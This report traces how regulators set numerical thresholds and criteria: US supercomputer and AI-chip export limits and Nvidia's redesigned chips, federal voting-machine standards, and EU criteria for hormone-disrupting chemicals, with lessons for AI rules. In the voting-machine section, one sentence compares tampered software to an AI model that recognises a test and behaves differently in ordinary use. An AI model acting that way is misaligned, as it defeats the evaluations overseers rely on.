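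Congress added a notice requirement in November 1997, in the defence authorisation act for the 1998 fiscal year. Section 1211, which Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604* reproduces, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The exporter needed a licence if any of five departments and agencies objected within ten days. A company that gave notice could therefore ship a 5,000 MTOPS machine to a Chinese university if nobody objected.

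The president could raise the 2,000 figure after sending Congress a report on whether other countries already sold such computers, all the computers' potential military uses, and how those uses would affect national security. The new level took effect after 180 days, which Congress cut to 60 in October 2000. The law set both the metric and the threshold, but explicitly allowed the president to change only the threshold.

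The number went out of date quickly. In 1999 a desktop computer with Intel's Pentium III scored about 1,300 MTOPS, according to the Arms Control Association. By October, less than two years after the act, a single Motorola chip scored 2,469 and one from AMD scored 2,130. President Clinton had announced a new notification level of 6,500 in July, but the waiting period delayed it until January 2000.

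### From 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration, later renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, wrote each increase into the export regulations. A rule in the Federal Register (1999) raised the civilian threshold to 12,300 MTOPS, and the bureau raised it to 20,000 the following March. In October, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) ended the separate military threshold because officials no longer believed that computers with eight processors were harder to obtain or assemble than those with four. *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (Bureau of Export Administration, 2001) gives the spread of powerful computers, including clusters of PCs, as the reason for the next increase. A rule in the Federal Register (2002) made the last increase.

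| In force from | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | GAO |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 | Federal Register |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | Bureau of Export Administration |
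| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | Federal Register |

Buyers working on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or on missiles could not use these exemptions. The threshold for all other buyers rose 27-fold in just over six years.

The 2001 rule also set the statutory notification level equal to the licence threshold. Any computer fast enough to require notice now also required a licence, so from March 2001 exporters no longer had to give separate notice. The notification procedure, which Congress had created in 1997, fell out of use without being repealed.

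### Clusters of ordinary computers

In December 2000, government and industry experts told Congress's auditors that MTOPS was an "outdated and invalid" way to decide which computers needed a licence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) explains that the score depended heavily on a processor's clock speed and left out how fast the computer retrieved data from memory or moved data between its parts. At a 1997 meeting under the Defense Department, specialists found that real performance differed from the calculated figure by a factor of two. A computer that scored 20,000 MTOPS and needed no licence might therefore outperform one that scored 30,000.

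Clustering was a bigger problem. Engineers can link ordinary computers through a network and divide a large calculation among them. Each computer may be well below the threshold, so a buyer can import them all without a licence. Experts knew of clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the threshold at the time. A better score for individual machines would not have solved this problem, and neither did any of the three alternatives to MTOPS that a Commerce advisory committee had examined.

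Clusters were harder to run than to build, according to officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of calculations and move the data by hand. A Defense Department analysis in October 2001 concluded that a cluster did not match a stand-alone high-performance computer. The State Department still argued in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible. The Defense Department's finding suggests that the threshold continued to make military computing slower and more laborious for some countries, even if it could not prevent it.

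### Increases that followed the market

Congress had asked for an assessment of military risk before each increase, but the reports it received were mainly about what manufacturers could sell. The president's 1999 report discussed the economic importance of the American computer industry but did not assess how the newly available computers would affect national security. The August 2000 report mentioned only 22 of the 172 military applications that a government-sponsored study had identified on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Forty-seven of the 172 ran on computers between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the increase released to civilian buyers. Officials chose 28,000 because they expected a computer with eight processors, rated at 26,000, to be widely available in early 2001.

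GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) criticises the increase to 190,000 MTOPS more severely. The administration had justified it by predicting that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would be widely available by early 2002. GAO contacted the ten companies named in the president's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The increase also affected little trade. In 2001, exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and officials approved 15. Computers at or below the new threshold could meet 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs.

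The United States also acted without its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinated export controls. Their threshold was still 28,000 MTOPS. American companies could therefore sell a 100,000 MTOPS computer to China without a licence, but their foreign competitors could not.

The administration had a serious argument for letting the threshold follow the market. It wrote in 1999 that computers of every speed had military uses, so no threshold could separate dangerous computers from harmless ones. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, mentions that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a 958 MTOPS supercomputer, which was slower than a 1999 desktop. If the administration was right, Congress had asked for a judgement that the MTOPS scale could not support, and officials could only choose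 a level they thought they could enforce.

That does not excuse a wrong prediction about which computers were on sale. Officials had also made little effort to find out how a computer's speed related to the danger it posed. In 1998 GAO recommended that the Defense Department assess how countries of concern used fast computers and at what performance levels. The department replied that it had already "considered" national security, and it never produced evidence of the assessment.

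### Adjusted Peak Performance

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance, which it measures in weighted teraflops. A teraflop here means a trillion floating-point operations per second. The new measure counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, and gives extra weight to vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once. If V is the combined peak speed of a computer's vector processors in teraflops, and N that of its other processors, then:

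Adjusted Peak Performance = 0.9V + 0.3N

A computer with 1,000 non-vector processors, each capable of 10 gigaflops (10 billion operations per second), has a peak speed of 10 teraflops and scores 0.3 × 10 = 3 weighted teraflops. With vector processors, it scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. The new licence threshold was 0.75, so an exporter could sell a computer with up to 250 of the non-vector processors without a licence, or up to 83 of the vector ones.

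The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) chose the weights after comparing how vector and non-vector computers performed on a range of applications, and called the 0.3 a rough approximation. MTOPS had given higher scores to cheap processors that could perform several short operations at once for sound and video. A processor that did four 16-bit operations in the time of one 64-bit operation scored 4 × 0.5 = 2 instead of 1, though it was no better at scientific calculations. MTOPS also arguably underrated the specially built vector supercomputers that officials most wanted to control.

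The new formula also left out memory and the connections between processors. Officials had considered measures that included them, but those measures were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. The officials chose a formula that was easier to calculate than MTOPS and then set the threshold high enough to allow for the clusters China had already built. The bureau expected licence applications to fall by about 90 per cent, but this meant only six fewer in six months because the old threshold affected few exports by then. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the report to Congress had again failed to cover all three required subjects.

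### Why replacing MTOPS took eleven years

Critics of MTOPS agreed that the government should stop using it but disagreed about what should replace it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argued in 2001 that no measure would work and that the government should abolish the controls. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought that controls on software were more reliable. Another idea was to count a computer's processors, but engineers had no agreed definition of a processor.

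The 1998 act also required President Clinton to keep the controls, although he said in January 2001 that he favoured ending them because no meaningful measure existed. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the relevant provisions. Meanwhile the president could relieve pressure from industry by raising the threshold, which took months and needed no agreement on a new formula.

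GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) recommended an expert panel. More than three years later, in 2004, specialists from government and industry met and settled on Adjusted Peak Performance. The Wassenaar countries, of which there were by then 40, also had to agree, and they did so in December 2005.

Congress never updated section 1211 to match. McLoughlin and Fergusson had suggested that the new formula might need Congress's approval, because the act refers to MTOPS. The administration sent Congress a report under the act and went ahead. When the Bureau of Industry and Security raised the new threshold in 2011, the president again reported to Congress under the act. In 2017 President Trump delegated this reporting to the Commerce Department. The US Code prints section 1211 as a note under an older export law. Congress repealed that law in 2018, but the Code still includes the note and its figure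 of 2,000 MTOPS. In practice the agencies use the newer measure, Adjusted Peak Performance. In August 2026 the regulations, as republished by CustomsMobile, still required applicants to state it for a computer.

Outdated thresholds also remained in the regulations. One provision exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a requirement to notify Congress of certain sales to states that supported terrorism. By 1998 the controls it referred to started at 2,000 MTOPS, so the exemption no longer covered anything. Officials overlooked it each time they raised the thresholds and did not remove it until 2006.

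### The A800 and H800

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips for AI. A chip needed a licence under the main test if it met both of these conditions:

- a processing score of at least 4,800, which is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length of each operation in bits;
- a speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips.

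The second condition covered the speed of the links between chips, which MTOPS did not measure. That speed matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. But the rule applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a manufacturer could avoid it by lowering either figure.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, did so within weeks. Its A100 could perform 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes per second. It introduced the A800 for China, with the same processing score but a data rate of 400 gigabytes per second. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, calling the Chinese version the H800.

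| Chip | Processing score | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Caught by the October 2022 test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 400 | No |

This was clear but lawful regulatory arbitrage. The H800 had more than three times the processing score set in the rule, and slower links need not slow training much. If each training step takes 0.9 seconds of calculation and 0.1 seconds of data exchange at 600 gigabytes per second, reducing the speed to 400 lengthens the exchange to 0.15 seconds and the whole step from 1 second to 1.05, an increase of 5 per cent. Jobs that exchange more data slow down more, but engineers can reduce the delay by calculating and exchanging data at the same time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

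In October 2023 the department removed the link-speed condition, so any chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a licence whatever its link speed, including the A800 and H800. To stop manufacturers from splitting one powerful chip into several weaker ones, the department added a test of performance density, which is the processing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of 1,600 and an area of 250 square millimetres had a density of 6.4, above the new limit of 5.92, so it needed a licence even though its score was a third of 4,800.

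Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new rule. It scored about 2,370, just under a lower threshold of 2,400 for less dense chips. That was about 15 per cent of the H100's score, so this time Nvidia had to give up most of the processing power that the rule was meant to control. But the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, which helps when a finished model generates text, and the rule did not measure memory speed. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July the government said that it would grant licences.

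### The case for a crude number

Supporters of MTOPS knew about its faults but, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, believed that without a clear alternative "an imperfect benchmark is better than no benchmark". The measure gave exporters and officials a common way to classify any computer, and the government could raise the threshold as technology improved.

The record of the 1990s partly supports the use of numerical thresholds. Between November 1997 and August 1999 the government approved 4,092 fast computers for export to tier 3 countries, and only 141 required a licence. Officials could process that many sales because they used a performance score to decide which ones to review. A rule that covered any computer "useful for advanced weapons" would have forced exporters to guess which sales it restricted, since nearly every computer was useful for that purpose. Training compute is appealing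 as a threshold for AI models because it also gives regulators a number for deciding which cases to review.

Some of the failures had little to do with the measure. Russia obtained 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory by evading the licence rules, and a Chinese military institute acquired a Sun computer through a distributor in Hong Kong. In early 2002 American officials had about 700 inspections outstanding in China, where the government decided when they could visit. Even with a perfect formula, they would not have known where a computer had gone after delivery.

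The defence is less convincing on stability. Between 1999 and 2002 the threshold for civilian buyers changed five times, and each change depended partly on forecasts from companies that wanted to sell faster computers. A checkable score helped officials apply the threshold consistently, but not decide where to set it.

Using a crude number also made the chip rules easier to correct. Nvidia's published specifications showed how it had changed its chips, so officials could identify the condition it had used to escape the rule and remove that condition. The correction still took a year, during which Chinese companies could buy the A800 and H800 without a licence.

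## US voting machines bought before the federal standards were ready

Officials could correct an outdated export threshold by publishing a new number, but replacing a poor voting machine costs money. In 2002 Congress gave states money to replace their old machines, set deadlines for doing so, and created a commission to write guidelines for the new ones. The commission adopted its first guidelines 19 days before the main legal requirements took effect.

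### Money first, guidelines later

The presidential election of 2000 came down to a few hundred votes in Florida, where officials argued over punch cards that voters had not pierced cleanly. Congress responded with the *Help America Vote Act of 2002*. It authorised $325 million to replace punch-card and lever machines, at $4,000 per precinct, and another $3 billion over three years to help states meet new requirements.

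A state that took the replacement money had to remove its punch-card and lever machines by the November 2004 election or, with a waiver, by the first federal election after 1 January 2006. If it missed the deadline, it had to repay the money in proportion to the share of precincts still using the old machines. For example, a state that received $8 million for 2,000 precincts and still used punch cards in 500 of them would owe $2 million. A state that replaced every old machine with an insecure model owed nothing, as long as the model met the Act's general requirements.

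Those requirements, in section 301, applied from 1 January 2006 to every voting system used in federal elections. A system had to let voters check and correct their choices, be accessible to disabled people, produce a paper record and stay within a fixed error rate. Congress left most of the technical detail to the new Election Assistance Commission (EAC). A committee chaired by the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, would draft guidelines for the EAC to adopt. The EAC can't impose requirements on states, so the guidelines are voluntary unless state law makes them compulsory.

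The Act treated the existing federal standards as the first guidelines until the EAC adopted better ones. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) had approved those standards six months earlier, on 30 April 2002, according to its *Voting System Standards*. They made little difference at first, because the vast majority of systems used in the 2004 election had qualified under the previous standards, from 1990, according to *Preliminary Analysis of E-Voting Problems Highlights*.

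The EAC started late. The Act called for four commissioners within 120 days, by 26 February 2003, but the EAC's *Annual Report Fiscal Year 2003* gives 13 December 2003 as the date the agency was established. Two months later the commissioners announced $2.3 billion in grants to states, according to *U. S. Election Assistance Commission Begins Work by Announcing $2.3 Billion Dollars* (2004). The drafting committee began work only in July 2004. It reported in May 2005, and the EAC adopted the guidelines on 13 December 2005, according to the EAC's *Technical Guidelines Development Committee (TGDC); Initial Report* (2006).

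Even then, the guidelines did not take effect until 24 months after adoption, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines*. The first system completed the EAC's certification programme in February 2009, after a 17-month evaluation, according to Route Fifty's *EAC certifies first voting system under voluntary guidelines testing program* (2009). If a state had waited for the guidelines before ordering machines, it would have had 19 days to install them. Waiting for a certified machine would have made it miss the deadline by three years.

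The timetable would hardly have worked even if everyone had met their deadlines. The committee had nine months from the appointment of its members, and the EAC then had to give its advisory boards 90 days to comment. Counting from February 2003, the standards could not have been adopted before late February 2004, which would have left manufacturers about eight months to design, test and deliver machines for the November election.

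### What states bought

Many states chose direct recording electronic machines, typically touchscreens that store votes in memory. The Act encouraged this by requiring every polling place to have at least one such machine, or another system equipped for disabled voters. Many were paperless, so voters had no paper ballot or printout to check.

The Act required a "permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity", but it did not require the voter to see it. A paperless machine could arguably comply by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. If it had stored a vote for Smith as a vote for Jones, the printout would also show Jones, and a recount would repeat the mistake. The 2005 guidelines included specifications for printers that show voters a paper record, while "neither requiring nor endorsing" them.

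The Government Accountability Office's *Elections* (2005) reviewed more than 80 reports on electronic voting. Some systems did not encrypt votes or audit logs, so an intruder could alter both without detection. Reviewers also found that someone could change the ballot definition file so that the machine recorded votes for one candidate as votes for another. Other machines had weak passwords or easily picked locks, and some manufacturers had installed uncertified software versions.

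Some of these problems had caused machines to lose or miscount votes in federal elections. But many of the findings concerned one model or one local election, and experts disagreed about how common the problems were. The auditors expected the EAC's work to have little effect on the 2006 elections.

By then the purchases were difficult to reverse without new funding. The FEC's standards called for machines that would last ten years in normal use. Suppose a county paid $3 million for paperless touchscreens in 2004 and replaced them at the end of 2007, when the new guidelines took effect. It would lose about $2 million of remaining use and also have to pay for the new machines. The federal replacement programme wouldn't pay a second time, because it covered only precincts that had used punch cards or levers in November 2000. If the county kept the touchscreens for their full ten years, it would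 still be using them in 2014.

### An error rate fixed by reference

Section 301(a)(5) is the Act's most precise requirement. A system's error rate must comply with section 3.2.1 of the FEC standards "in effect on the date of the enactment", which was 29 October 2002.

The FEC's *Voting Systems Performance and Test Standards* set limits on errors per ballot position. A ballot position is any place where a voter could enter a vote, including those left blank, so a ballot with 100 such places counts as 100 positions. Section 3.2.1 sets a target of no more than one error in 10 million positions and a maximum of one in 500,000 for testing. Both rates apply separately to each step, such as scanning the marks or adding up results from several machines.

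To check the maximum, a tester runs a large number of votes through the machine. If its true error rate is p, the chance that it gets through n positions without an error is:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≈ e<sup>−pn</sup>

For 95 per cent confidence, n must be large enough that a machine with an error rate of p would have only a 5 per cent chance of a perfect run. Since e<sup>−3</sup> is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, so n = 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For a rate of one in 500,000, n is 1.5 million positions, or 15,000 ballots with 100 positions each.

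The official figure is slightly higher because the test compares two rates, the target and the maximum, with a 5 per cent risk of a wrong verdict in either direction. The tester accepts the machine once its record is 19 times likelier at the target rate than at the maximum, since 0.95/0.05 = 19. For a perfect run, this gives:

n = ln 19 / (0.000002 − 0.0000001) ≈ 1.55 million

The standards then give these rules:

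- A machine that makes an error within roughly the first 27,000 positions fails.
- A machine that reads 1,549,703 positions without an error passes.
- If the first error comes between those points, the machine must read another 1,576,701 positions without an error.

Passing doesn't prove that a machine meets the target of one error in 10 million positions. By the rule of three, proving that would take 30 million positions without an error. But the standards describe the maximum error rate as "more than accurate enough to declare the winner correctly in almost every election". In an election with a million ballots of 100 positions each, a machine at that rate would make about 200 errors at each step, spread over all the contests.

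This is the kind of statistical test Levy and Perl want for AI, with a defined error, a numerical threshold and a known risk of a wrong verdict. But Section 3.2.1 contains two error rates, a target and a maximum, and the Act doesn't specify which is binding. A machine that makes one error in two million positions is well within the maximum but misses the target by a factor of five.

Because Congress referred to the standards as they stood on a particular day, only Congress can change the binding rate, although the EAC can put a stricter figure in its voluntary guidelines. The test procedure was in an appendix that section 301(a)(5) doesn't mention, so it could still change. That was fortunate, because reviewers complained that the appendix's table for a different test, of how long machines run between failures, didn't match the standard formulas. The 2005 drafters were able to revise the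 appendix in response.

Freezing the error rate has probably done little harm, because an acceptable rate of misread marks doesn't change much. MTOPS thresholds, by contrast, became obsolete as computers grew faster every year. The bigger weakness is that the rate covers so little.

The Act expressly excludes voters' mistakes from the error rate. If a confusing layout led one voter in 200 to choose the wrong candidate, a contest with a million ballots would have 5,000 wrong votes. The FEC wrote that it needed more research before it could set an error rate that included human mistakes.

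The test also mainly detects random errors, so it provides little evidence about security. Someone can tamper with the software so that a machine counts perfectly in the laboratory but shifts votes on election day, much as an AI model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Running another million ballot positions through the machine would not reveal such tampering.

The rate also excludes breakdowns. The FEC had a separate reliability test, designed to accept machines that averaged 135 hours between failures. At that average, about one machine in ten would fail during a 15-hour election day, counting any fault that disrupts the machine for more than ten seconds. Section 301 didn't require machines to meet even this limit.

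### Nearly two decades to version 2.0

The committee that drafted the 2005 guidelines called them interim. It wanted more precise, testable requirements and better security, but left these for a second version because they would affect the basic design of machines, and such changes "cannot reasonably be made and tested in time" for the 2006 elections.

The Act requires three votes for any decision, but the EAC had no quorum from December 2010 and no commissioners from December 2011, according to its *2013 Activities Report* (2014). Its staff released a modest revision of the guidelines for public comment in August 2012 (EAC, *VVSG Version 1.1 Volume 1*, 2012), but the agency could not adopt it until new commissioners arrived in January 2015. Two years later, the agency was still using the 2005 guidelines to certify a modified system (EAC, 2017).

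In October 2017 the EAC (2017) expected to release version 2.0 the following year. It lost its quorum again in March 2018, for almost a year, and adopted version 2.0 on 10 February 2021, according to the EAC's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Migration* (2025). The new version requires that an undetected software fault cannot change a result without leaving evidence, which in practice requires a record that the voter can check.

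After version 2.0 was adopted, the EAC (2022) did not accredit a laboratory to test against it until November 2022. The EAC (2025) announced the first certification, of Hart InterCivic's Verity Vanguard 1.0, in July 2025, more than 22 years after the Act. By October 2026, the EAC's *Certified Voting Systems* listed four systems. In September that year, VotingWorks (2026), a non-profit manufacturer, announced that its system was the first open-source one to earn federal certification.

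Systems certified under older versions of the standards remain certified. Without that rule, election officials would have had no certified machines to buy for most of the past five years. The rule also lets manufacturers keep selling and modifying old designs, which is cheaper than developing new ones.

Although the guidelines are called voluntary, most states now require federal certification. *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it* (Stella, 2026) reports that, according to VotingWorks' director, it could offer its system in nearly every state after certification, compared with very few before. Stella also reports that President Trump fired the commissioners in July 2026. The staff can still certify machines, but nobody can update the guidelines until new commissioners take office.

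### The case for the deadline

Congress could have postponed the deadline until the guidelines were ready, as the EU later did for radio equipment. Defenders of the Act can reply that punch cards had already put one presidential election in doubt, and that waiting for the first certified machine would have kept them in use through the elections of 2004, 2006 and 2008. The electronic machines also let many blind voters cast a ballot in private.

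The deadline worked against punch cards because anyone could see, without a test, whether a precinct still used them. States gave them up because they had accepted money on that condition. Section 301 didn't ban punch cards, and a county using them could even meet the rule on warning people who had voted for too many candidates by running a voter education programme.

This defence justifies removing the old machines quickly, but not replacing them with paperless ones. Optical scanners were already on the market, and the paper ballots they read were a record made by the voters themselves. Congress could have required a paper record that voters could check, and an inspector could have confirmed that a machine produced one by looking at it. Blind voters would still have needed equipment that read the ballot aloud.

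States could also limit the damage by leasing machines instead of buying them, which the Act let them do with the replacement money. A short lease might have cost more per year, but it would have let a state replace its punch cards on time and choose again once the guidelines were ready.

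## EU criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals

In 2012 EU lawmakers barred hormone-disrupting chemicals, with some exceptions, from disinfectants, insect sprays and other biocides. They gave the European Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying them. The Commission missed the deadline. Sweden took it to court and won, but the new criteria did not apply until June 2018. In the meantime officials had to use interim criteria based on cancer and reproductive harm.

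### Harm, mechanism and cause

Hormones carry signals between distant parts of the body and help control growth, metabolism and reproduction. In 2002, a UN programme defined an endocrine disruptor as a substance from outside the body that alters the hormone system "and consequently causes adverse health effects". The European Commission's communication *on endocrine disruptors and the draft Commission acts setting out scientific criteria* (2016) explains that toxicologists normally ask only whether a substance does harm, but to call it an endocrine disruptor, they must also show that it acts on hormones and that this action causes the harm.

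Experts can disagree about each step. A hormone level that rises for a day and then returns to normal may only show that the body is adapting. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) advised in 2013 that brief, minor changes are generally not adverse, while lasting changes that impair an organ may be. It left individual cases to expert judgement. A hormonal change can also be a result of illness rather than its cause. For example, a chemical that makes rats too ill to eat will probably change their hormones. In 2016, standardised tests existed only for oestrogen, male hormones, thyroid hormones and the production of steroid hormones. A substance that disrupted insulin could meet the definition, but there was no standard way to show it.

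The Commission thought it would be very difficult to obtain "conclusive" proof that a change in hormones caused a particular harm, so it required only reasonable evidence that the link is biologically plausible.

Scientists also disagreed about potency, the strength of a substance's effect at a given dose. The Commission illustrates potency by comparing sugar with artificial sweeteners, which all taste sweet, although most sweeteners work in much smaller amounts. If the criteria included potency, a weak disruptor might escape the ban. The Commission decided that potency affects how much risk a disruptor poses but does not determine whether a substance is a disruptor.

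A related dispute is whether disruptors have a safe dose. Regulators usually find the dose below which a chemical does no harm to animals, then set the limit for people at a small fraction of it, such as 1 per cent. The Commission declined to decide whether this method works for disruptors, because the criteria only had to identify them.

These choices mattered because the law regulates disruptors mainly by hazard rather than risk. In the Commission's analogy, a lion is always a hazard but is not a risk when locked in a zoo. A manufacturer therefore can't keep a disruptor on the market by showing that few people come into contact with it, unless the chemical qualifies for an exception.

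### The interim criteria

Article 5 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 528/2012* (2012) forbids the approval of active substances with endocrine-disrupting properties that may harm humans. Officials can make an exception if the risk is negligible, the substance is essential against a serious danger to health or the environment, or refusing it would do disproportionate damage to society. A 2009 law on crop pesticides contains a similar ban with narrower exceptions. It required the Commission to present draft criteria for identifying such properties by 14 December 2013.

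Until the Commission adopted its criteria, officials used existing hazard classes as a proxy. Category 2 in these classes means that scientists suspect a substance of causing the harm, on weaker evidence than category 1 requires. The biocides law had two interim tests:

- A substance in category 2 for both cancer and reproductive harm counted as a disruptor automatically.
- A substance in category 2 for reproductive harm that was also toxic to hormone-producing organs "may be considered" a disruptor.

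The automatic test was easy to apply to a substance that already had both classifications. But cancer and reproductive harm don't always involve hormones, and hormone disruptors can cause other kinds of harm. Three imaginary substances show how the interim criteria could differ from those that applied from 2018.

| What the substance does in animals | Interim criteria | Criteria from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
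| Causes liver tumours and damages sperm by poisoning cells directly (category 2 for both) | Disruptor | Not a disruptor |
| Blocks male hormones and reduces fertility, with damage to the testes (category 2 for reproductive harm only) | Officials may decide | Disruptor |
| Blocks thyroid hormones and impairs the metabolism of adults, without causing cancer or reproductive harm | Not a disruptor | Disruptor |

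The European Commission's impact assessment, *Defining criteria for identifying endocrine disruptors* (2016), stated that the interim criteria used as a proxy were "not able to correctly identify" disruptors in the light of recent science. The Commission's consultants screened 347 pesticide substances and 98 biocide substances and found that the criteria flagged some that did not appear to be disruptors and missed some that did. The screening was quick and used only existing evidence, so it did not settle whether any particular substance was a disruptor.

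The biocides law began to apply on 1 September 2013, so the interim criteria should have been needed for just over three months. They lasted four years and nine months because lawmakers had given them no expiry date.

### The 2013 draft and Sweden's lawsuit

The Commission had drawn up criteria and made them public by the summer of 2013. Critics said the criteria had no basis in science and would harm the EU's internal market. In an editorial, toxicology journal editors called the Commission's approach "scientifically unfounded precaution", and other scientists published rebuttals in two journals. In July, the Commission's Secretary-General, Catherine Day, ordered that an impact assessment be done before any criteria were adopted, according to Greens/EFA, the green group in the European Parliament.

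The assessment compared four options for the Commission: keep the interim criteria, adopt the 2002 definition, add categories for weaker evidence, or add potency. It estimated the effects of each on health, the environment, farming, industry and trade, but did not recommend one.

Sweden raised its concerns in October 2013. The Commission replied in February 2014, after the deadline had passed, that it intended to carry out the assessment and hold a public consultation. Sweden then formally asked the Commission to act, which a government must do before it can sue an EU institution for inaction. The Commission answered in May that the work was under way, and Sweden sued in the EU's General Court on 4 July 2014. *Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2016), a note by the Council of the European Union's lawyers, records that France, Denmark, the Netherlands and Finland supported Sweden. The Council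 and Parliament, which had written the law, also supported Sweden.

The General Court of the European Union ruled for Sweden on 16 December 2015. In its *Judgment in Case T-521/14 Sweden v Commission* (2015), the court held that the regulation imposed a "clear, precise and unconditional obligation" to adopt criteria by a set date. The Commission had argued that the date was only a target, but the judges pointed out that lawmakers had never changed it and that the Commission had never asked them to.

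The court held that the scientific criticism was irrelevant to whether the Commission had to act. Possible harm to the market did not excuse the Commission either, because lawmakers had already weighed free trade in biocides against protecting health and the environment, and the Commission could not reopen that decision. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the draft Commission regulation amending Annex II* (2017) quotes a translation of the ruling, which said the criteria had to rest on scientific data about the endocrine system "independently of all other considerations, in particular economic ones". That requirement was hard to reconcile with the assessment's long annexes on farming and trade.

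The impact assessment didn't justify the delay either. The regulation didn't require one, and the court said the deadline would have applied even if the Commission ought to have carried one out. If officials needed more time to get the science right, they could lawfully have proposed a later date to Parliament and the Council. The Commission later moved the date for radio equipment itself, but it couldn't do so here because lawmakers had put the date in the regulation.

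### What the judgment could not do

In a case about failure to act, the court can only declare that an institution has broken the law. The EU treaties then require the institution to comply. The court could not write the criteria, set a new deadline or fine the Commission. The interim criteria stayed in force, and the ruling did not cancel approvals that officials had given under them.

According to the Food Packaging Forum's *EDCs*, a Commission representative said on the day of the judgment that the impact assessment would finish in 2016 and a decision would follow, but he gave no date for the decision. The judgment still added pressure, since the Commission afterwards promised to present criteria before the summer of 2016 and published drafts on 15 June.

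Sweden's case also depended on the fixed deadline. The AI Act requires the Commission to update its thresholds only "when necessary", so a similar lawsuit would be much harder to win.

### Two sets of criteria

The 2016 drafts were based on the 2002 definition, but the Commission later added an exemption for substances designed to attack the hormones of pests. An insecticide might, for example, kill caterpillars by blocking the hormone that makes them moult. Under the exemption, officials deciding whether it was a disruptor would have ignored any harm that this mechanism did to bees or crabs, because they belong to the same phylum as caterpillars, the arthropods. Officials would still have considered harm to fish or birds.

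The Commission argued that such mechanisms were not expected to affect vertebrates and that these substances would still have to pass a risk assessment. It also needed the exemption to win enough votes from member states, according to Scholz (2017) of Parliament's research service. On 4 October 2017, Parliament objected to the pesticide criteria by 389 votes to 235, with 70 abstentions, which prevented the Commission from adopting them. In its resolution, Parliament argued that the paragraph created an exception to the ban and that only lawmakers could do this. It had a strong case, since the provision would stop the ban from applying to these substances, according to the minutes of a committee meeting.

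The Commission deleted the paragraph. Neither Parliament nor the Council objected to the new draft by 9 April 2018, according to a Commission notice reproduced by Chemycal. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/605* contains the final pesticide criteria, which applied from 10 November 2018, nearly five years after the original deadline for a draft.

The European Commission adopted the biocide criteria separately, as a delegated act, and nobody objected to them, so *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/2100* (2017) still contains the exemption. The same insecticide could count as a disruptor when sprayed on a crop but not when used against flies in a barn. The practical difference is smaller than it looks, because the biocides law bans disruptors mainly for their effects on humans, while the pesticides law also bans them for their effects on wildlife.

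The two sets of criteria are otherwise almost the same. A substance is a disruptor if it causes an adverse effect by altering the endocrine system. Officials presume that such an effect in animals is relevant to humans unless there is evidence that it isn't. Assessors weigh positive and negative results, the design and quality of the studies, and how well the results agree, but the criteria set no score or cut-off number. A manufacturer can therefore predict the outcome for a well-studied substance, but not for one whose studies conflict.

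### Guidance and assessments

The EU's food and chemicals agencies, EFSA and ECHA, wrote guidance on how to apply the criteria. They received more than 1,800 comments on a draft from national authorities, industry and other groups, according to the Food Packaging Forum. The agencies published the final version in June 2018, the month the biocide criteria took effect.

Guidance can make a legal test stricter or looser without a vote. Parliament complained that an early draft of the guidance defined a hormonal mechanism as a sequence of measurable events, each necessary to the harm, supported by robust experiments. The criteria require only that a substance alter the endocrine system. Under the draft's definition, a substance known to disrupt hormones might not be identified as a hormone disruptor if scientists could not yet trace every step.

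Parliament also wanted the criteria to state that assessors could use test data from closely related chemicals. It argued that without such data, manufacturers would benefit if nobody had tested their substances properly, which would "reward lack of testing with non-action".

Officials normally apply the criteria when a substance comes up for approval or renewal, so working through the substances on the market takes years. The criteria also don't apply to procedures in which the relevant committee voted before the start date. A biocide that passed its committee vote in May 2018 and received a ten-year approval might not be assessed against the criteria until about 2028, unless the Commission reviewed it early.

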